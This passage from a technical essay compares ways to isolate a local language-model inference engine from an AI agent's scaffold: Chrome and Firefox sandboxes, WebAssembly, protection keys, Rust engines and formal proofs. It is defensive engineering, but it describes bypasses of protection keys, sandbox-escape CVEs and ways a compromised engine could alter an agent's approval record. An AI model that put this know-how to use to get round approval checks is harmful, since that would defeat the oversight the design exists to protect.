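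A list of sandbox types in Chromium (2021) describes the model's sandbox as equivalent to that of the GPU process, which handles graphics. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, also speeds up the arithmetic in a language model.) The details differ between operating systems:

- **Linux.** A filter controls which requests a process can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Chromium gives the model process the GPU process's filter, with one extra memory operation allowed.
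- **macOS.** Chromium's *on_device_model_execution.sb* (2023) permits connections to graphics drivers, some shared memory, and reading and writing in the user's cache and temporary folders.
- **Windows.** The process runs in an AppContainer, a Windows feature that restricts access to files, the network and other resources.

The evidence on whether Chrome sandboxes the model process on Linux is contradictory. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform* lists the process as unsandboxed on Android and on Linux, except for ChromeOS, but the table was last updated for Chrome 128 and may be out of date. In Chromium (2017), the code that identifies unsandboxed process types doesn't include the model process. Another revision of *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform* lists the Linux GPU process as unsandboxed too, in which case a sandbox equivalent to the GPU process's would offer no protection.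 Developers who want to copy Chrome's design on Linux should check the restrictions on a running process.

### Firefox's inference processes

Firefox has had a dedicated process for machine learning since version 130 (tarek, *Add a new remote type `inference`*). The process includes a JavaScript engine because some of the libraries need one. Mozilla's *Architecture* gives minimal privileges as one reason for the separate process. Another is that Android may kill a process that uses too much memory, and losing the inference process is better than losing the whole browser.

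Mozilla's developers originally ran these libraries as WebAssembly, a restricted format for compiled code. Mozilla's *Speeding up Firefox Local AI Runtime* explains that the developers replaced one library with a native C++ version for speed. Firefox also includes llama.cpp as native code, so it relies more on the process boundary than before.

Mozilla's *HWInference* describes a newer design that runs native engines in a process without JavaScript. llama.cpp runs there when a preference is enabled. The sandbox is similar to the GPU process's but blocks access to the display and fonts. On macOS, the process has its own restrictions, while on Linux and Windows it uses Firefox's general policy for helper processes.

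Firefox runs two copies of this process, one for requests from web pages and one for the browser's own features. An earlier edition of Mozilla's page describes a single shared process, in which a memory error triggered by a web page could have exposed text from the browser's own features. With two processes, that text is in a different address space from the web pages' requests.

A web page also can't choose a model file. For speech recognition, it can request only a language. Firefox looks up the corresponding model in a table compiled into the browser, and the main process handles the user's consent and the download.

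Firefox stops restarting either process after a set number of unexpected exits in a row. A similar limit in an agent would make it harder to leak a secret one bit at a time through repeated crashes. Some leakage would still be possible because a clean shutdown resets the count.

Firefox keeps the conversation history for text generation in the inference process. If an agent did the same, its scaffold should keep a separate copy, because a stray write by the engine could otherwise change the only record of what the user had requested or approved.

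### Conditions for the returned-text assumption

A separate process doesn't automatically make the returned-text assumption true. The scaffold's developers can rely on it if they meet these conditions:

1. The engine and the scaffold share no writable memory.
2. The engine's process can't debug the scaffold or change its files, settings or tools.
3. The engine's process has no other channel to the scaffold's resources.
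4. The code that decodes replies is safe for every possible sequence of bytes and enforces limits on size and time.
5. The scaffold treats crashes and timeouts as possible results of a model call.

These conditions have to hold even if an attacker controls the engine completely. Chromium's guide for reviewing messages between processes similarly tells reviewers to assume that the less trustworthy process is compromised.

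Shared memory is dangerous even when it contains only replies. Suppose the engine writes a reply there with a declared length of 100 bytes. The scaffold checks the length, but the engine changes it to 10,000 before the scaffold copies the text. If the scaffold reads the length again when it copies, it overruns its buffer. Under the rule of 2, developers should therefore copy certain messages out of shared memory before decoding them. An agent that uses shared memory for speed can do the same, as long as it limits the size of the copy and never reads the original again. This relaxes the first condition, but only for a region that contains only messages. Sharing the weights is safe if the engine can only read them.

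**Debugging and file access** matter because a compromised process could use either to change the agent's permissions, as a compromised Ollama server could. Access to tools matters too, because an attacker who replaces a program that the scaffold runs gains the scaffold's rights.

Other channels include the network, a password store, and any program on the machine that accepts commands from the engine. Open files and environment variables that the engine's process inherits from the scaffold can also provide access, so the scaffold should pass on only what the engine needs.

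**The decoder** must turn any input within the size limit into either a string or an error:

```
decode(b) ∈ Strings ∪ {error}     for every byte sequence b of at most N bytes
```

It must also finish within a set time and change nothing else in the scaffold. Chromium's developers allow their Rust JSON parser to read untrusted data in a privileged process, and an agent could use a similar parser.

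**Crashes and timeouts** require a change to the rule for a model call:

```
{ ∀r. Q[r/reply] }   reply := call(prompt)   { Q }

where r ranges over Strings ∪ {crashed, timed out, error}
```

The proof about `approved` still works. But many languages report a failure by jumping to separate error-handling code. Suppose a scaffold sets `approved` to true for one command, runs the command, asks the model to summarise the result and then sets `approved` back to false. If the model call fails, the jump may skip the reset, and the next command could run without approval. A proof that covers only successful calls would miss this mistake.

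If all five conditions hold, the proof depends on the decoder, the operating system and the sandbox's configuration instead of on the engine having no memory errors. Chromium similarly describes the aim of its sandbox as a guarantee of what code can and cannot do "no matter what its inputs are".

The conditions protect the scaffold's state but not the text it sends to the engine, as Ollama's memory leak showed. Chromium's guidelines also warn that side channels (indirect signals such as timing) may reveal something about earlier inputs. They recommend separate sessions when one model serves several purposes.

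### One agent in four placements

An agent might edit files, run commands after a person approves them and use one local model. Its developers could load the engine into the agent's process, start it as a child process under the same account, sandbox that child process or put the engine in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The table covers the case where an attacker controls the engine.

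| Condition | Same process | Child process, same account | Sandboxed process | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared writable memory | No | Yes, unless the developers add some | Yes, unless the developers add some | Yes, unless the developers add some |
| No debugging of the scaffold | No | Depends on the operating system | Yes, if the sandbox blocks it | Yes |
| No changes to files, settings or tools | No | No | Yes, if the sandbox excludes them | Yes, if no shared folder contains them |
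| No other channel | No | No | Mostly, but a graphics driver may remain | Mostly, but virtual devices remain |
| Safe decoder with limits | No, the engine can bypass it | The scaffold must provide it | The scaffold must provide it | The scaffold must provide it |
| Crashes and timeouts as results | No, a crash ends the scaffold | The scaffold must handle them | The scaffold must handle them | The scaffold must handle them |

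As with OpenClaw's llama-server, a child process under the same account protects the scaffold from stray writes but not from an attacker who can run code.

A sandbox can meet these requirements if its policy suits the agent. Chromium's Linux documentation describes a mechanism that stops a sandboxed process from reaching the network directly or seeing other processes, which should also keep it from attaching a debugger to them. But copying a browser's policy unchanged could leave an agent exposed. Chrome's macOS policy allows the model process to write to the user's temporary folder. That may be harmless for a browser, but some agents save a command as a temporary script and run it. A compromised engine could alter the script after a person approves it, so the agent should keep such scripts somewhere the engine can't write.

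Sandboxing only the engine also avoids the problem with putting all of Goose in a container. The engine needs just a model file, a processor and a way to exchange messages. The scaffold and its tools stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can still edit files and run commands.

A virtual machine adds a second operating system, and an attacker who takes control of that system still has to escape the virtual machine. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, enforces that boundary. Chromium's developers list hypervisors among the most privileged software on a computer, so a flaw in one could be worse than a flaw in an ordinary process. Shared folders and clipboards also weaken the separation. As with a container, a virtual machine protects the agent only if the agent's developers put only the engine inside it.

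### Access to the graphics processor

Language models run much faster on a GPU, but giving the engine access to one weakens its sandbox. The engine sends work to the GPU through a driver, part of which normally runs in the kernel. A memory error in that part could give an attacker control of the whole machine, including the scaffold. According to Chromium's list of sandbox types, graphics drivers and some other system interfaces "may not be expecting untrusted input".

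Drivers can also force developers to loosen a sandbox. On Windows, Chromium prepares WebNN models in a separate process, and its developers left out the AppContainer sandbox there because hardware drivers were incompatible with it. For Gemini Nano, Chromium (2023) loads the relevant drivers before the sandbox starts so that they can open the files and libraries they need. The process has not yet received a prompt at that stage, which limits what an attacker could do.

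Tenable's *CVE-2026-6296* describes a heap overflow in ANGLE, a library that translates web pages' graphics commands for these drivers. A crafted page could trigger the overflow and "potentially perform a sandbox escape". Chromium's developers rated the flaw Critical, and Google fixed it in April 2026. Tenable's entry doesn't describe a successful escape or connect the flaw to the model process.

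Dawn, the graphics library that Chrome uses to load drivers for the model process, has also had a Critical flaw, CVE-2026-17651, in which it did not sufficiently validate untrusted input. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists the flaw among 370 security fixes released in July but gives no further details, so it is unclear whether a prompt to Gemini Nano could have reached the faulty code.

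An agent can avoid this exposure by running its model on the CPU and denying the engine access to the GPU. Chrome does something similar for translation on Windows, where the model runs in a stricter sandbox for services that only perform calculations. This may be fast enough for a small model, but a large one could become too slow to use.

### Memory, latency and start-up time

Chromium's and Mozilla's documentation describes some drawbacks of running models in separate processes but gives no measurements. The model takes up most of the memory, and Gemini Nano needs several gigabytes whichever process it runs in. Moving an engine out of the scaffold's process doesn't require a second copy of the weights, because the scaffold doesn't use them. Firefox passes the inference process an open file, which some engines can map into memory without first copying it.

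Running several engine processes can use more resources than running one. Firefox's two processes don't share model state, so if both use the same model, each needs its own working memory. The operating system may be able to share the weights between them if both map the same file. Mozilla's engineers discuss this trade-off in gregtatum's *Enable GPU support for onnx-native*, a request in the project's bug tracker. One process would save resources, but keeping JavaScript out of the process with GPU access leaves less code for an attacker to exploit. According to a comment there, much of the older process's overhead comes from loading a full JavaScript runtime. An agent's engine wouldn't need that runtime.

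Sending text between processes should add little delay. At about four bytes per token, a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes up 32 KiB, which a modern computer can copy in microseconds. The much larger KV cache stays in the engine's process. Images and video take longer to transfer, though decoding them usually takes longer still.

A virtual machine needs extra memory for its own operating system and may not have full access to the GPU. Mozilla's developers give the example of Metal, Apple's graphics interface, which a virtual machine may list as available even though it doesn't work. The engine would then have to run on the CPU.

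Start-up time depends mainly on loading the model, so the first request in Goose is slow even though its engine has no separate process to start. A scaffold can avoid reloading the model for each request by keeping its engine process running. Firefox does this for a short time after generating text, then shuts the process down to free its memory. After a crash, the scaffold must load the model again.

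## Isolation without a second process: WebAssembly, protection keys and memory-safe engines

A scaffold and an engine can share a process without sharing all of its memory. Developers can compile the engine to WebAssembly, a format for code that can address only the memory assigned to it, or use protection keys, a processor feature that turns access to groups of memory pages on and off. They can also write the engine in a memory-safe language so that it makes fewer stray writes. An agent such as Goose could then remain a single application, with no server to start or supervise.

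### WebAssembly's linear memory

A compiled WebAssembly program is called a module, and it runs inside a host, which can be a browser or any other program with a WebAssembly runtime. The host allocates a block called linear memory, and the module refers to positions in this block instead of machine addresses. Suppose the block is 1,000 bytes long and starts at address 50,000. A read at position 16 goes to address 50,016. A read at position 1,200 would go to 51,200, outside the block, so the host has to stop it:

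```
if position + size of access > length of block:   stop the module (a "trap")
otherwise:                                        use address start + position
```

This bounds check covers every read and write the module makes. If llama.cpp overran a buffer inside WebAssembly, it could damage other data in its own block, but not an approval record outside that block. A trap ends the call with an error, and the scaffold can keep running.

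Checking every memory access takes time. SpiderMonkey's *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), a post from the developers of Firefox's JavaScript engine, explains how browsers usually avoid these checks. A 32-bit position can't exceed about 4 GB, so the browser reserves 4 GB of addresses for each module and makes the unused part inaccessible. An out-of-bounds position falls in the inaccessible part, and the processor stops the access with no extra instructions. The reservation uses addresses, which are plentiful on a 64-bit machine, but hardly any physical memory.

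The Memory64 option lets modules use 64-bit addresses and therefore more memory. No browser can reserve every 64-bit address, so the engine must again use explicit bounds checks. According to SpiderMonkey's developers, programs run 10% to more than 100% slower in this mode, and browsers limit the memory to 16 GB.

Unlike an ordinary llama-server, a module also has no direct access to the operating system. It can call only the functions that the host supplies, so it can't open files unless the host supplies a function for opening them.

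WebAssembly does little to protect the data inside a module's own memory. *MSWasm* (2022), which develops a memory-safe extension of the format, points out that unsafe programs remain unsafe when compiled to WebAssembly. An attacker can still corrupt an engine's copy of the conversation and then use the corrupted engine to mislead the host.

The boundary also depends on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code. *Fix Memory64 bounds checking and overflow checks in BBQ* (ccarley2, February 2026) reported incorrect bounds checks in one of the compilers in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. WebKit's developers have fixed the bug. Mozilla has a regression test for a similar mistake in Firefox, which skipped the check for some large 64-bit positions and then used only their lower half. A mistake of this kind could let a module reach the host's memory, though neither record describes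 an attack.

### RLBox and the data that comes back

Firefox's developers use WebAssembly to confine C and C++ libraries inside the browser's processes. According to Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, they compile each library to WebAssembly, translate the result into C and link it into the browser. RLBox is the C++ library that manages the exchange between the browser and the confined code. Firefox confines six libraries this way, for fonts, audio, XML and spelling. It runs llama.cpp in the separate inference process instead.

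Confinement alone doesn't make a library's results safe to use. For example, a browser might use the width returned by an image decoder to decide how many bytes to copy. If an attacker controls the decoder, a false width can make the browser's own code overrun a buffer. RLBox gives every value from a confined library a special type, so the compiler can catch code that uses the value without checking it first.

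An agent would face the same problem with replies. Suppose a confined engine has 1,000 bytes of linear memory and returns a reply position of 900 and a length of 200 bytes. A scaffold that copies the reply without checking these values would read 100 bytes beyond the engine's memory and might send them to the model on the next turn. Passing in a prompt is worse. The scaffold commonly gets a free position from the engine and writes the text there. If the position is false and the scaffold doesn't check it, the scaffold itself writes outside the engine's memory, possibly over its own approval record.

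Libraries sometimes need to call the browser too, for example to read a file, and the browser has to treat every such request as hostile. Similarly, a scaffold that gives its engine a function for reading the model file should make sure the function can't read any other file.

Mozilla also documents a build option that links the libraries as native code, with no isolation. Code that works under WebAssembly may fail in this build. Under WebAssembly, each running copy of a library has its own global variables, but native copies in one process share them, so one copy can overwrite a setting that another is using. Firefox's automated tests don't cover this build. An agent that falls back to a native engine on some machines would lose its isolation there, and its developers would need to test that version separately.

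### wllama and its limits

wllama is a version of llama.cpp compiled to WebAssembly, mainly for use in web pages. It runs the engine in a worker, a background thread with its own JavaScript environment. The page and the worker exchange messages in a binary format that labels each field with a type and, for text and arrays, a size, as the developer notes for wllama explain. This resembles the typed messages that Chromium's guidelines recommend between processes.

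Version 3 of wllama replaced much of the project's own code with the inference component of llama-server. The release guide lists tool calling and chat templates among the features that came with it. The component may also have brought memory errors, but WebAssembly should confine their effects to the engine's linear memory. The same applies to errors in the GGUF parser, which also runs inside the module.

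Memory is the first practical limit. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 3.5 GB at four bits per parameter. In the earlier example from Goose, 8,192 tokens of conversation needed another 1 GiB. Together, the model and the conversation exceed the 4 GB that 32-bit addresses can reach, before counting the engine's other buffers.

Version 3.0.0 of wllama began requiring Memory64 and dropped Safari support, according to that version's documentation as reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@wllama/wllama*. The documentation for version 3.4.1 describes a compatibility mode for Firefox and Safari but warns that performance is much slower when Firefox uses the GPU in this mode. Browsers limit a single file to 2 GB, so users have to split larger models. In one loading mode, a 4 GB model occupies 4 GB of main memory even if half its layers run on the GPU.

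WebAssembly code reaches the GPU through WebGPU, a browser interface for graphics and calculation. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added WebGPU code to llama.cpp and, in *Llamas on the Web*, compared it with two other browser frameworks, WebLLM and Transformers.js, using a small Llama model. Their version had 29% to 33% lower peak memory use and generated tokens 54% to 69% faster, but it processed prompts 21% to 51% more slowly. Slower prompt processing matters for agents because they often send long conversations and tool results, although the KV cache reduces this work.

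On some devices, the new code also matched or beat llama.cpp's code for a particular manufacturer's GPU. Since the new code can also run outside a browser, that comparison doesn't measure how much WebAssembly slows inference. The slowdown probably matters less when the GPU does most of the arithmetic, because WebAssembly's bounds checks apply only to work on the CPU.

Using the GPU also weakens the isolation. Google Research's *Unlocking 7B+ language models in your browser*, which describes another browser engine for language models, explains that WebAssembly limits the engine's main memory but not its use of the GPU. WebGPU requests go to native browser code and then to a graphics driver. In Chromium-based browsers, the native code is Dawn, the C++ library that had a Critical flaw in 2026. Setting wllama's number of GPU layers to zero avoids this path, but the slowdown may rule out larger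 models.

### WASI-NN runs the model outside the sandbox

A WebAssembly agent can use a local model without running the engine in WebAssembly. WASI-NN is an interface through which a module asks its host to run a model. Bytecode Alliance's *Machine Learning in WebAssembly*, from the organisation behind the Wasmtime runtime, describes the sequence:

1. The module hands the host a model as one or more arrays of bytes.
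2. The host prepares the model to run.
3. The module supplies the input tensors and asks for the calculation.
4. The host runs the model, and the module collects the output.

The first version of WASI-NN in Wasmtime used OpenVINO, a native inference engine. In later code, shown in docs.rs' *wasmtime-wasi-nn 41.0.2*, the host looks up an engine for the model's format and passes it the model bytes supplied by the WebAssembly module. A crafted model file can therefore reach a native parser outside the sandbox, even though the program that supplied the file is confined.

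This sandboxes the wrong component for the returned-text assumption. If the scaffold is the WebAssembly module, its linear memory is ordinary memory in the host's process, and a stray write by a native engine in that process can change it. If the scaffold is part of the host, it shares memory with the engine, as Goose does. A host could run the engine in another process, but WASI-NN doesn't require it.

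wasi-nn accepts whole models rather than a fixed list of operations because, according to its repository, machine-learning operations change too quickly for such a list. The module can use the host's fast native engine, and the host stays protected from errors in the module's own code. A developer who sees "WebAssembly" in an agent's description should still check whether the engine runs inside the sandbox or in the host.

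### Protection keys

An operating system manages memory in pages, typically 4 KiB each. On 64-bit x86 processors that support protection keys, each page carries one of 16 key numbers. A register, a small store inside the processor, holds two bits for each key. One bit blocks all access to pages with that key, and the other blocks only writing. Each thread has its own settings, so one thread can have access to a page that another thread cannot use.

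A scaffold could put its own data under one key and the engine's under another:

| Moment | Scaffold's pages | Engine's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Read and write | Read and write |
| During the call | No access | Read and write |
| After the call | Read and write | Read and write |

If the engine then overruns a buffer and reaches the page that holds `approved`, the processor blocks the write. Changing the protection-key settings takes a single instruction and no switch into the kernel, so it is fast enough for a scaffold to do on every call.

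This works only if the scaffold keeps its data on separate pages. Rust programs normally share a memory allocator with C++ libraries, so Goose would need a second heap. It would also need a separate stack for the engine, because the ordinary stack holds the scaffold's return addresses.

The mechanism is fast because the instruction that changes the register, WRPKRU, doesn't require special privileges, but this is also its main weakness, since any code in the process can run it. *The Endokernel* (2021) warns that attackers can bypass the keys by reusing fragments of code that contain this instruction. An attacker who controls the engine could jump to such a fragment, restore access to the scaffold's pages and change them. *Garmr* (2021) explains that XRSTOR, an instruction that restores saved processor state, can also change the register.

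An attacker can also use system calls to bypass protection keys. One Linux call assigns a new key to a page, which could let the attacker move the scaffold's data into the engine's group. Linux also provides a special file through which a process can write to its own memory, and the kernel doesn't apply the keys to those writes. A key-based sandbox therefore has to filter system calls, but the scaffold runs in the same process and may need some of those calls.

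Reusing key numbers can also break isolation. A program can release a key while some pages still carry its number, and if the operating system then gives that number to another component, the component gains access to those pages. *Efficient Sealable Protection Keys for RISC-V* (2020) calls this a use-after-free, by analogy with the memory bug. Its design delays the reuse of a key until no page carries it, and adds hardware that restricts the switching instruction to an approved range of code. The prototype runs on an open-source RISC-V processor, so it doesn't help someone with an ordinary Intel or AMD laptop.

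On existing processors, the remedies control the code that can run. *ERIM* (2018) inspects a program's machine code and allows the switching instructions only where an attacker can't misuse them. It has to search for the instructions' byte patterns everywhere, because a pattern can occur by accident inside other instructions and an attacker can jump to it. *The Endokernel* describes removing the switching instruction from untrusted code and routing every switch through a guarded entry point. *Unlimited Lives* (2022), a design for rolling a process back after a fault, also concludes that protection keys need controls like these before they can isolate untrusted code.

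These are general designs rather than finished products for inference engines. An engine may load graphics libraries and other native code while it runs, and the inspection would have to cover all of it. Even then, the keys protect only memory. They don't stop an engine under an attacker's control from opening files or using the network with the agent's rights.

Protection keys are a stronger defence against memory errors that don't give an attacker control of execution. Even without inspection of the engine's code, they can stop an out-of-bounds read from reaching the scaffold's secrets and a stray write from changing an approval. An attacker could still use a memory error to take over the engine and then change the register that sets the keys' access permissions.

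### Inference engines written in Rust

Safe Rust's ownership rules and array bounds checks prevent most of the errors in llama.cpp's advisories, if the engine itself is written in Rust and isn't just a Rust binding around C++. Candle, Hugging Face's machine-learning framework, has a GGUF loader written in Rust.

That loader had a mistake similar to one in llama.cpp. In June, pjdurden (2026) reported in *fix(gguf): bound tensor size against file before allocating* that Candle multiplied a tensor's declared dimensions without checking for overflow. The developers had already limited other sizes in the loader but missed this calculation. The overflow stopped the program in debug builds, which developers use for testing, but in the release builds that users run, the number wrapped round, as it does in C++.

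The consequences differ between llama.cpp and Candle, however. In the 8-bit example, a tensor of 16 by 17 one-byte numbers needs 272 bytes, which wraps to 16. llama.cpp could allocate 16 bytes and then write past them. Candle allocates a list that records its length as 16 and reads exactly 16 bytes from the file into it. If safe code later tries to read the hundredth number, Rust stops the program. pjdurden describes false sizes and huge allocations but no memory corruption.

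Even if a false declared size doesn't wrap, it might make the loader request far more memory than the computer has, which can end the agent's process. The proposed fix uses checked arithmetic and compares the result with the number of bytes left in the file. By 12 June, the project had merged a size check separately, and pjdurden's proposal covered only the multiplication inside that check, which could still wrap.

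Rust doesn't guarantee memory safety in code marked `unsafe`. Engines commonly use such code to skip array bounds checks in the busiest loops, to call native libraries and to convert raw bytes into numbers. A loop that skipped those checks and used the dimensions in the example without checking them could run past the 16 bytes. Reviewers can at least find this code by searching for the word `unsafe`, as they can with Go's `unsafe` package in Ollama.

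Memory-mapped files are a less obvious exception. Mapping makes a file on disk appear as a range of memory, so an engine can use the weights without copying them first. Rust's safety guarantees depend on data not changing while the program holds an ordinary read-only reference to it, but another program can edit the file on disk during that time. The engine might check a length in the file and later read a different one. A scaffold can reduce this danger by keeping model files where neither its tools nor other programs can change them.

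Rust's compile-time checks also don't cover how a GPU uses memory. docs.rs' *ferrum-quantization 0.7.4* documents a package built on Candle that lets an Apple GPU use a mapped GGUF file directly. According to a comment in its code, callers must keep the mapping in place for as long as anything refers to it. The compiler can enforce this for ordinary Rust references but not for the GPU's use of the file, so releasing the mapping too early could cause the same kind of lifetime error as in llama.cpp's Android binding. GPU programs, known as kernels, are often written in other languages, and Rust's compiler doesn't check their memory accesses either.

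Functions that look safe can also rely on faulty `unsafe` code. RustSec, the advisory database for Rust packages, labels these cases "unsoundness". Two entries from 24 November 2026 report that functions in hugepage-rs, a package for allocating memory in large pages, could cause undefined behaviour. An engine written in safe Rust would inherit such a flaw if it depended on the package.

Candle itself appears to have few, if any, published advisories. DepScope's *candle-core*, an automated package page from April 2026, lists no known vulnerabilities in version 0.10.2 and labels it "safe to use". The problem that pjdurden described two months later shows that this label is weak evidence of safety. Candle's record looks better than llama.cpp's, but security researchers have examined llama.cpp far more, so advisory counts are a poor way to compare the two.

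Replacing llama.cpp with a Rust engine would remove many likely memory errors, but it would not create a boundary between the engine and the agent's scaffold. An attacker who exploited a remaining error could still reach the scaffold's data. If a developer also ran the Rust engine in WebAssembly or a separate process, an attacker would need both a flaw in the engine and a way out of its confinement.

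### Robust safety

A program is *robustly safe* if it keeps a stated property when linked with arbitrary code, including code written by an attacker. An in-process agent needs this guarantee. The scaffold's developers would prove a property of the scaffold that held whatever the engine did, so nobody would have to verify llama.cpp. The frame rule of Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues expresses a similar idea for a small memory-safe language.

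Rao, Georges and colleagues (2023), in *Iris-Wasm*, prove such properties for WebAssembly modules. They use Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One of their examples involves three modules. The first manages stacks (lists that grow and shrink at one end), the second is a client that uses them, and the third is unknown. The client creates a stack, adds two numbers and applies a function from the unknown module to each. It then stores the stack's length in a variable g. The theorem has this form, for every unknown module that passes WebAssembly's type check and some restrictions on its form:

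```
{ modules ready to start }   run the client   { g = 2, or the program has trapped }
```

The unknown function can return any numbers, but it can't change the length because it can't reach the memory that holds the stack. Before running a module, a host automatically type-checks it, which includes checking that each instruction receives values of the right type. The unknown code can pass this check even if it has bugs.

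In the approval example, the engine replaces the unknown module, and `approved = false` replaces `g = 2`. A proof of this kind would show that either the record is still false after the call or the program has trapped, so `run` doesn't execute in either case.

In a second example from Rao and colleagues, the unknown module instead calls the stack module's functions and may pass them a false address. The proof succeeds only because those functions check each address before using it. A scaffold that lets its engine call back for files or messages would need similar checks, and a proof about the scaffold would fail if any were missing.

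The theorems describe WebAssembly 1.0 as its official standard defines it, not the machine code that a browser produces, so they do not rule out a faulty bounds check like the one in WebKit. The host in the proofs is a small language that imitates the core of WebAssembly's JavaScript interface, not a full browser. The theorems hold only if every function that the unknown module receives from outside meets the proof's conditions. The theorem about the client covers only runs that finish, so an engine could still loop forever.

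None of these proofs covers a real inference engine. The theorem about unknown code could in principle apply to an engine without anyone examining its source, but it does not cover wllama. wllama uses Memory64, threads and instructions that process several numbers at once, none of which belong to WebAssembly 1.0, and it hands work to the GPU through WebGPU. *Iris-WasmFX* (Legoupil, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) later extended the framework to a different feature, stack switching, which lets a module pause one task and resume another. Legoupil's thesis also covers the memory-safe extension MSWasm.

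The proofs also take a lot of work. The stack module is only 637 bytes, yet verifying it took about 3,800 lines of Coq. Rao and colleagues expect automation to reduce this work. An agent's developers could also reduce it by putting the approval record and the few functions that change it into a small, separate module. They would then have to verify that module and the code that consults it before running a tool, but not the rest of the scaffold.
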